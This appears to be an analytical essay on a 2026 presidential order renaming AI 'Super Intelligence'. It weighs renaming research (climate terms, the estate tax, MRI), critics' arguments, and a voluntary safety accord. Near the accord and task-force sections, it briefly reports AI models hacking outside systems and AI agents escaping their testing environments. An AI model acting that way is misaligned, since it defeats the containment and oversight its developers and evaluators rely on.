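In a 2002 memo, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised President George W. Bush's administration to use the term "climate change" because it was "less frightening" than "global warming", which he thought had catastrophic connotations. His advice closely resembles Kratsios's claim. Stefkovics and Zenovitz (2023), in *Global warming vs. climate change frames*, quote the memo and review more than a decade of later research on the two terms.

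In the most famous experiment, reported in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz surveyed 2,267 Americans in 2009. Of those asked about "climate change", 74.0% at least leaned toward believing it was happening, compared with 67.7% of those asked about "global warming". Republicans accounted for most of the difference, with 60.2% believing in climate change and 44.0% in global warming. About 86% or 87% of Democrats believed in it under either name, and the differences among independents were too small to be reliable.

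A plausible reason, according to Schuldt and colleagues, is that a snowstorm seems to contradict "global warming" but is easy to reconcile with "climate change". They also suggested that Democrats had firmer opinions, which new wording is less likely to change.

*Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change" more than "global warming"* (The Psychologist, 2020) describes a flaw in the question. One group read that the world's temperature may have been "going up" and the other that it may have been "changing", so the groups judged different claims as well as different names. Someone who thinks the temperature rises and falls naturally could sincerely accept that it has been changing but reject that it has been going up.

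The effect didn't last. Soutter and Mottus (2020), in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, repeated the experiment with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They found that 88.8% believed in climate change and 88.0% in global warming, a difference that chance could easily explain, and conservatives were no more affected than anyone else. *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020) reports another American replication with no effect on belief, though people attributed "climate change" to natural causes more than they did "global warming". *The Psychologist* suggests that people hold their opinions more firmly once an issue becomes political, so wording matters less.

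Those experiments measured belief, but Kratsios's claim is about worry. Stefkovics and Zenovitz asked about worry directly, in telephone surveys of about 30,000 people in 30 European countries in 2021. They asked half of the respondents how worried they were about "global warming" and the other half about "climate change", in an otherwise identical question. The two groups were equally worried. People expected slightly less harm from "climate change", but that result disappeared in a simpler statistical test. They also cite an American survey from 2014 and an Australian one from 2022 that found no difference in worry.

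Luntz seems to have been right about the associations. In a 2014 study that the same review covers, "global warming" brought up more negative feelings than "climate change" did. If these results all hold, people can find one name more unpleasant than another and still worry just as much about the problem. The last step of Kratsios's argument could fail in this way. The studies come from different countries and years, so the comparison isn't strict, but it is closer to his claim than anything in the research on names for AI.

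In one of the American experiments in the review, Republicans thought "climate change" was a more serious problem than "global warming", while Democrats thought the opposite. This also suggests a risk for the White House, because if "Super Intelligence" reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats equally, national worry wouldn't change.

### "Estate tax" and "death tax"

People who believe that names can sway opinion often cite the estate tax, the US federal tax on large inheritances. Republicans have called it the "death tax" for decades, and according to Business Insider's *Republicans say 'death tax' while Democrats say 'estate tax'*, the term has helped turn the public against it.

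Evidence that a new name changes public opinion is mixed. Good Authority, a political science site, reports a 2002 experiment by the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, in which 72% of Americans wanted to repeal the tax when it was called the "estate tax" and 75% when it was called the "death tax". The article treats the phrase's influence as a misconception and traces Americans' attitudes to taxing inheritances back to at least a 1935 survey. But researchers who polled more than a thousand people wrote in HuffPost that the name "death tax" significantly changes how Americans view the tax. An effect of a few points would fit both accounts, since even a three-point difference can be statistically significant in a large enough survey.

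Telling people which estates owed the estate tax changed opinion much more than the tax's name did in 2002. The Los Angeles Times reported in *People like the estate tax a whole lot more* (2019) that 27% of Americans in a 2017 poll wanted to keep the tax, compared with 46% of those who were also told that it applied only to estates worth more than $5 million. That is a difference of 19 points, versus three for the name, although the comparison is rough because the polls were 15 years apart.

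The issue a question raises can also matter more than the name it uses. Birney, Graetz and Shapiro (2006), in *Public Opinion and the Push to Repeal the Estate Tax*, found that support for repeal appeared overwhelming when pollsters presented it as a matter of fairness, but majorities preferred to reform the tax when pollsters presented it as a choice between priorities. Americans may likewise react differently to "Super Intelligence" in a story about medical research than in one about layoffs.

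### Medical scanners and modified food

Hospital scanners are the usual example of a renaming that worked. Physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) in the 1930s and 1940s, and scientists learned to make images of the body with it in the 1970s. A strong magnet lines up the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, radio waves disturb them, and the signals they give off reveal where different tissues are. "Nuclear" refers only to those nuclei. The scanner needs no radioactive material and, unlike an X-ray machine, doesn't expose patients to ionizing radiation. In the early 1980s, as hospitals were buying their first scanners, American radiologists dropped "nuclear" to reassure patients and called the technique magnetic resonance imaging, or MRI, though chemists still say NMR.

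The change of name from nuclear magnetic resonance to MRI is well documented, and so is doctors' concern that "nuclear" would alarm patients. Some accounts add that radiologists wanted to keep the machines out of nuclear medicine departments. In the popular version, the new name also led frightened patients to accept scans, but no survey seems to have measured their fear before and after the change. MRI did become routine, but it would probably have spread under a worse name because it gave doctors excellent pictures of the brain and spine.

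The renaming of genetically modified food is closer to what Trump is doing, because the government chose the word. A 2016 federal law requires food companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients, and under Department of Agriculture rules that became compulsory in 2022, the standard term is "bioengineered" rather than "GMO". Critics objected that many people wouldn't recognize the term. Private "Non-GMO" labels remain on thousands of products, so shoppers still see the old name, usually as something to avoid.

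There isn't good evidence that the term "bioengineered" made people less afraid of genetically engineered food. There is better evidence that plain disclosure reduces opposition. In 2016 Vermont briefly required labels with the words "produced with genetic engineering". Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk estimated in 2018 that opposition to such food then fell by 19% in Vermont compared with the rest of the country. Shoppers may have felt more in control because they knew what they were buying.

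### How a new name picks up the old one's associations

As long as people treat "SI" as a translation of "AI", they will feel the same way about both. Later events also affect the new name's reputation directly. If a company announces that "SI" will replace 5,000 of its staff, those workers will have a reason to dislike "SI" even if they never disliked "AI". The psychologist Steven Pinker called this process the euphemism treadmill, because each polite replacement stops sounding polite and has to be replaced too.

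A British nuclear site went through something similar. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. The operator renamed the site Sellafield in 1981, though it may have had ordinary administrative reasons and was not necessarily trying to calm the public. In late 1983 a television documentary that still used the old name, *Windscale: The Nuclear Laundry*, reported an unusual number of childhood leukemia cases nearby, and a discharge of radioactive waste from the site contaminated local beaches. As the bad news continued, "Sellafield" soon developed a bad reputation too.

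MRI escaped this because patients had little to fear from the scanner. They might have thought "nuclear" meant radiation, and dropping the word removed that mistake. Most of them had also never heard of the machine under its old name, so there was little reputation to carry over. Doctors ordered and explained the scans, so a fairly small profession could settle what nearly everyone else would call them. No political party had an interest in keeping the old name in use.

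AI has few of these advantages. The word "artificial" probably does give some people mistaken ideas about it, but the worries they report are mostly about jobs, bills and loss of control, which make just as much sense under the new name. Most adults have already used an AI tool, so the old reputation is well established. No single profession decides what the public calls AI, and in a YouGov poll 53% of Americans said the old name was better. The new name also came with a president's signature during an election campaign.

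The changes also differ in kind. Radiologists only dropped an alarming word, "nuclear", while Trump replaced the mildly unattractive "artificial" with a word that makes the technology sound more powerful. The closest match to the MRI case is a child who learns "SI" before "AI".

### An experiment that would settle the question

A polling company could test the new name in a few weeks. Take the 64% of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast in September, a figure that Ortutay and Sanders report. Suppose that the new name would lower this to 59%. The number of people needed for each wording is:

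n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages, written as 0.64 and 0.59. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the name has no effect. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives the pollster an 80% chance (the "power" of the experiment) of detecting the fall if it is real. The first part of the formula comes to about 7.85, the part in square brackets to 0.4723, and the squared difference to 0.0025:

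n = 7.85 × 0.4723 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,483

That is about 1,500 people per wording, or 3,000 in all. Detecting a fall to 61% would take about 4,100 per wording, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a fall of a single point would take more than 36,000 per wording.

These figures are for a simple random sample, which real polls rarely achieve. AP and NORC surveyed 2,140 people and reported a margin of error of 2.9 points, but the margin for a simple random sample of that size would be about 2.1. A similar poll would therefore need nearly twice as many people as the formula gives, or about 2,800 per wording to detect the five-point fall and 7,700 to detect the three-point one. It would need even more to test whether Republicans and Democrats react differently.

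Both groups should read the same description of the technology, with only the name changed. Without a description, some people who read "super intelligence" would think of machines far beyond human ability, while the other group thought of chatbots. The pollster would then be comparing opinions about two different things, the same mistake as in the first climate experiment. A third group could read "super intelligence" with no description, to show how much the name suggests by itself. The pollster should ask about jobs and safety separately, since a name could ease worry about one and increase worry about the other.

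Comparing polls from before and after September 2026 can't replace such an experiment. The AP and NORC poll ended the day before Trump signed the order. If a December poll found people calmer or more worried than they were then, the new name would be only one possible reason. By then, Americans had also been through a midterm election campaign, the grounding of every flight in the country, and the news that AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The rename also set off weeks of coverage about why people fear AI, which could have affected opinion even among those who never used the new term. And if the later poll used "Super Intelligence" in its question, both the date and the wording would differ between the polls.

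In a split-ballot experiment, both groups have seen the same news, so the news can't explain a difference between their answers. But the experiment measures the effect of reading a name once in a survey, while Kratsios presumably hopes for the effect of hearing it for years. Pollsters could measure the longer-term effect by repeating the experiment every few months. If the new name is developing a better image, the group that reads "SI" should become steadily calmer than the group that reads "AI". If it is taking on the old name's associations, the two groups' answers should grow more alike.

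## What critics and defenders said about a new name without new policy

Commentators judged the new name without experimental evidence, arguing mostly from what the words mean and what Trump seemed to want. Many were responding to Trump, whose speeches and posts were easy to quote, so only some of their objections apply to Kratsios's prediction that the name would calm people.

### The causes of fear stay where they are

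Lawler was the first to answer that prediction directly, writing on 1 October that AI "by any other name will likely seem as scary". He pointed to the data centers, career worries and warnings of catastrophe that would remain under a new name.

Lawler's allusion to Shakespeare's rose goes a little too far, because few people can inspect an AI system as easily as they can smell a rose. In Langer's experiments, people who knew almost nothing else about a system trusted it more or less depending on its name. Lawler's examples are better, because people notice a building site at the edge of town or a job search that goes nowhere regardless of what AI is called.

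In the AFP article on eNCA, Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, said the White House is genuinely concerned that the backlash could "stifle one of the key drivers of economic growth right now" and let China take the lead. But he called it "wishful thinking" to expect a rebrand that misdescribes the technology to turn public opinion around. He added that if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" seems "far more worrisome".

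That last remark is awkward for Kratsios because it grants his premise that the old name is partly responsible for people's fears. Dubé was giving a professional judgment and cited no data on the new name. The White House doesn't seem to have any either, and Trump may not have wanted it. The same article quotes his book *The Art of the Deal*, in which he says, "I don't trust fancy marketing surveys."

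Some people who work with names want to replace "artificial intelligence". Joe Alagna, who writes for a seller of web addresses, thought Trump "might be onto something" when he complained about the name in 2025. In *Trump Wants to Rename AI. I Say, Call It Smart IT*, Alagna argues that names set expectations, and that this one sounds experimental, unfinished and "a little threatening". He thought a name that sounded like science fiction no longer suited a technology that was already running support desks and building presentations.

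This is a clearer case against the old name than the White House made. But Alagna's replacement, "Smart IT", makes AI sound like office software, and it resembles the ".it.com" addresses his company sells. His reasoning supports a duller name than "Super Intelligence", and so do Langer's results.

Linehan (2026), in *Donald Trump's rebranding of AI is doomed from the start*, doubts that the new name will spread widely enough to calm or frighten anyone. He argues that rebranding campaigns always matter less than how people choose to speak. "Always" is too strong, since the renaming of MRI succeeded, though doctors had an easier job than Trump does. If Linehan is right, Dubé's fear that "super" will alarm people also matters less, because they will seldom hear the name outside the news.

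### What the word "artificial" tells people

Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. Litt (2026), a former speechwriter for President Obama, would rather draw more attention to that word. In *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, Litt argues that the language people share about AI already puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice".

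The word "artificial" is related to "artifice," which can mean skilled making or trickery, and both senses are useful here. "Super" describes only how good a system is, while "artificial" indicates that people made it. Particular people chose what to train it on and whom to sell it to, and the public can ask them to change it.

Eric Sammons, who edits the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, defends the old name for a different reason. In *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, Sammons (2026) argues that AI mimics human intelligence, sometimes remarkably well, but has no true intelligence of its own. He therefore considers "artificial" accurate, and he thinks "super" wrongly implies both that the machine has actual intelligence and that this intelligence is superior to ours.

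Sammons and Trump both take "artificial" to mean roughly "not the real thing", but they disagree about whether that is true of AI.

Sammons's distinction doesn't settle what AI can do. Less than two months after he wrote, Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof is valid even if the intelligence behind it is simulated. A bookkeeper replaced by a machine loses her salary even if the machine only imitates bookkeeping. The distinction matters more when people decide how far to rely on a chatbot, since someone who thinks it truly understands them may follow its advice too readily.

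The White House replies that the technology has outgrown its name. Schwartz (2026), in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, quotes the order's claim that today's capabilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term first came into use. Today's systems do far exceed what computers could do in the 1950s, but they are only catching up with what early researchers envisioned. McCarthy's proposal already supposed that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and ten years later Good was writing about machines that would far surpass the cleverest person.

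Tony Thorne, who writes about language, asked two chatbots about the choice of names. Thorne (2026), in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, quotes an answer from ChatGPT that favors "AI" as the established and fairly neutral term and warns that "superintelligence" can make a forecast sound like a description of something that already exists. The answer has no special authority, because it probably reflects the writing ChatGPT was trained on, most of which uses "AI". But the warning is a good one, and it applies to anyone who defends the name, as Guy Zidkia did, by pointing to where the technology is heading.

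All of this counters Trump's claim that the new name is more accurate, but Kratsios's prediction could still be right, because an inaccurate name can still ease fears. Litt's complaint may even describe an advantage for the White House, since a name that drew attention away from AI's makers would draw it away from people the public already distrusts. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and more Americans fear people who use AI to do harm than fear AI agents acting alone. The name would shift attention by making it harder to see whom to hold responsible and by emphasizing the machine's power instead. The historian Ronald Kline told AFP that "super intelligence" means "going beyond human intelligence".

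### Power and loyalty

Other critics focused less on the new name than on Trump's reasons for choosing it. Hendrix connects the change to "Trump's obsession with maintaining a dominant posture". He cites the AI Action Plan, whose stated goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He also cites Trump's remark about America.gov, a new website for looking up government information: "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins."

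Trump already wanted to win the same race when he called the technology AI, so he didn't need a new name to show it, though a boastful one suits that stance. The motive Hendrix describes is also compatible with the one Kratsios reportedly gave. If officials fear that a public backlash will hand the lead to China, as Dubé believes, calming the public is part of how they hope to win. Hendrix could therefore be right about Trump's motive even if Kratsios is right that the new name would ease fears.

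M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, thinks using the name is mainly a way for executives to show loyalty. In *SIgh* (2026), he calls it a "litmus test of fealty to President Trump" and argues that the heads of large companies have little choice but to use it, because the president's displeasure could cost their shareholders money. His example is Tim Cook of Apple, who cultivated Trump for years, fell out of favor after skipping one overseas trip with him, and later brought a golden gift to the Oval Office.

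Siegler lists several executives who passed the test by early October:

- Marc Benioff of Salesforce renamed a product called AIforce "SIforce".
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft used "Super Intelligence" four times in a blog post of about 500 words, and never wrote "AI".
- Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told Fox News, "I do like SI."
- Elon Musk wrote that "it's better", shortly before Trump gave him a national medal.

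Bezos's and Musk's remarks are among the warmest endorsements the name has received, along with Jensen Huang's. Their praise is poor evidence that they like the name, though they may, because both do business with the government and the president calls anyone who says "AI" an enemy. In these remarks, neither man explains what is better about the name.

A company's choice of name is a bad guide to what it has promised about safety. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's representatives attended the White House summit on 29 September but declined to sign the safety accord that six other companies signed. Nadella adopted Trump's term within two weeks of the summit. He may have had good reasons to refuse the accord, but using a word is an easier way to please Trump than accepting audits. Sundar Pichai of Google signed the accord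 but kept saying "AI" to investors.

Trump's opponents aren't the only people who object to his use of power. Sammons thinks that renaming the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario may be a harmless way to needle other countries during negotiations, and that "Department of War" describes what the department does. But he finds it Orwellian for a president to rename the most influential technology of the age.

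Defenders can reply that Trump only told his own staff which word to use, as any employer might, and that everyone else may ignore him. The Washington lobbyist who told AFP that the name wasn't worth a fight evidently saw little harm in it. Their argument is a fair defense of the order, but a weaker one of the posts in which Trump threatened people the order doesn't cover. Thorne asks whether technology labels should depend on "consensus or decree", and Trump's posts look like an attempt to apply a decree beyond its legal limits.

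Jason Blazakis, a former State Department counterterrorism official, thinks Trump has entered a larger argument between two camps in Silicon Valley, which he describes in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In the first camp, the investor Marc Andreessen, who has called AI a "universal problem solver", expects superintelligence to bring something like a utopia. Peter Thiel is more guarded but hopes AI will end decades of slow progress. The second camp, which includes Yudkowsky and Soares, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction.

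Trump clearly prefers the optimists' forecast, since his order promises "limitless opportunities". But the pessimists did at least as much to make the term "super intelligence" famous, and it owes a good part of its reputation to them, which is unfortunate for Kratsios because he wants the name to ease fears.

### Whether the name stands in for policy

The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) charges that the name change is "meant to distract from the very human problems with AI". The headline of TechRadar's *Trump wants to rename Artificial Intelligence 'Super Intelligence'* claims that Trump's real message is that he doesn't want to regulate AI.

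An earlier renaming gives this suspicion some support. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) saw this as a sign that priorities were shifting from reducing long-term risks to speed and competition with other countries.

The new order is different because it neither adds nor removes safeguards. Trump's UN speech, in which he promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in, supports TechRadar's charge better than the name "Super Intelligence" does.

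The administration also had AI policies before it had the new name. In March the White House published a seven-part framework for future legislation. Reporters described it as deregulation, but *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, counts five parts that call for new federal action, on subjects including child safety and AI-enabled fraud. Those are real public worries, but the framework only makes requests to Congress, so it provides no protection until Congress acts.

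Trump had chosen to rely on companies' cooperation for the most advanced systems. He withdrew one executive order in May because it "could've been a blocker" to American AI, and signed a milder one on 2 June. According to a commentary from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, the June order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share advanced models with the government before release. It also barred any interpretation that would require a license or advance approval.

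Policies accompanied the name, so it is unfair to accuse Trump of offering only a name. The better question is whether those policies were strong enough to give worried people a reason to relax.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the leaders of the six AI companies signed the Accord on the same day as the renaming order. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The layers include the companies' own controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

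Banks have long used a similar arrangement. The people who run a risky activity check their own work, an internal auditor checks that they did, and an outsider checks what the bank reports about itself. The board is supposed to step in if any of them finds something seriously wrong. Each check exists because the people responsible for the one before it might fail or have a reason to keep quiet.

Banks also have regulators who can punish them, and the Accord has no equivalent. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Stan adds that it carries no penalties and no timeline. A company that skipped an audit would break a promise but face no consequence under the Accord beyond embarrassment. Trump called the document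 "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The Accord does respond to a fear people report, that of losing control of AI. Basu writes that it followed "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This failure of OpenAI's internal safeguards is a good reason for outside audits and an equally good reason not to leave enforcement to OpenAI.

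Supporters disagreed about how much the Accord had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The Accord leaves room for later "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

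The one real advantage of a voluntary agreement is speed. Six companies could begin audits the following week, while a bill might spend a year in Congress. If the companies published the results, including the bad ones, the Accord might reassure some people. Otherwise, the public would have to rely on the word of executives whom most Americans distrust.

Mark Zuckerberg said at the White House that companies needed to build public confidence that AI works as intended. Huang made a similar point when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." He is probably the new name's most enthusiastic user, but by his reasoning people could come to trust safe AI under either name.

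### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump named the four leaders of his Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan reports that it has no statutory authority or budget.

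The Force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure, and AI companies. That could be useful, since a hospital network worried about AI-assisted hacking may not know which of a dozen agencies to call, and four senior officials can get an answer quickly. But the Force itself can't order a company to test or withdraw a model.

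The Force's members have more power in their ordinary jobs. Ferguson's FTC had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after AI agents escaped from their testing environments. That investigation didn't depend on Trump creating the Force, and it addresses the fear about loss of control more directly than the Force does, because the FTC can demand documents and take companies to court.

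Ferguson's two roles may conflict, because he must now coordinate with companies he is investigating. A defender could reply that his investigations will make those companies take the Force more seriously.

If the Force's 120-day review runs from Trump's announcement on 4 October, it ends around the start of February 2027. Until then, the Force offers worried people a little reassurance that somebody senior is looking into the matter.

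Stan contrasts the American approach with the European Union's. In May the EU ratified a Council of Europe treaty whose title includes "artificial intelligence," a term American agencies may no longer acknowledge. Unlike a presidential task force, a treaty creates legal obligations for governments, though ratifying one doesn't prove it will calm people.

### What the administration offered workers

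Kratsios reportedly expected the name to ease worries about jobs as well as safety. The administration did much less about jobs than about safety in these weeks. The Accord's main commitments concern the safety of advanced systems, and a model that passes a safety audit could still replace a bookkeeper.

The Force isn't designed around jobs either. Stan's list of groups doesn't include labor unions, and the Secretary of Labor isn't one of the four leaders. Kupor's role comes closest to dealing with jobs, but his office is responsible for the federal government's own workforce.

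The White House doesn't seem to have announced a new program for workers alongside the rename. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had already told the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on employment and to use available money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI.

Retraining addresses the fear about jobs better than a new name or a safety audit does. It works best when AI replaces one kind of work and leaves others alone, because a displaced bookkeeper, for example, can then train for another job. But most Americans expect AI to leave fewer jobs overall, and retraining doesn't make up for that loss. The school programs on SI.gov may help children prepare, but they don't retrain the parents who support them.

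### The midterm elections

Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November, five weeks after Trump signed the order. No pollster or campaign analyst seems to have measured whether the label changed any votes. AI itself was an issue in some races. Lawler reported a month earlier that opposition to data centers was hurting some congressional candidates' chances, but those disputes were about the centers' size and heavy electricity use.

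The election results couldn't have shown whether the new name reassured voters. Few voters had adopted it, and those who disliked Trump's approach to AI could vote against his party whatever he called the technology. The candidates' advertisements would be better evidence, because campaigns pay professionals to find reassuring words, and a Republican whose research showed that "SI" reassured voters had good reason to use it. Counting how often Republican advertisements used each term in races where data centers or jobs were an issue would show whether the president's party thought the new name worked.
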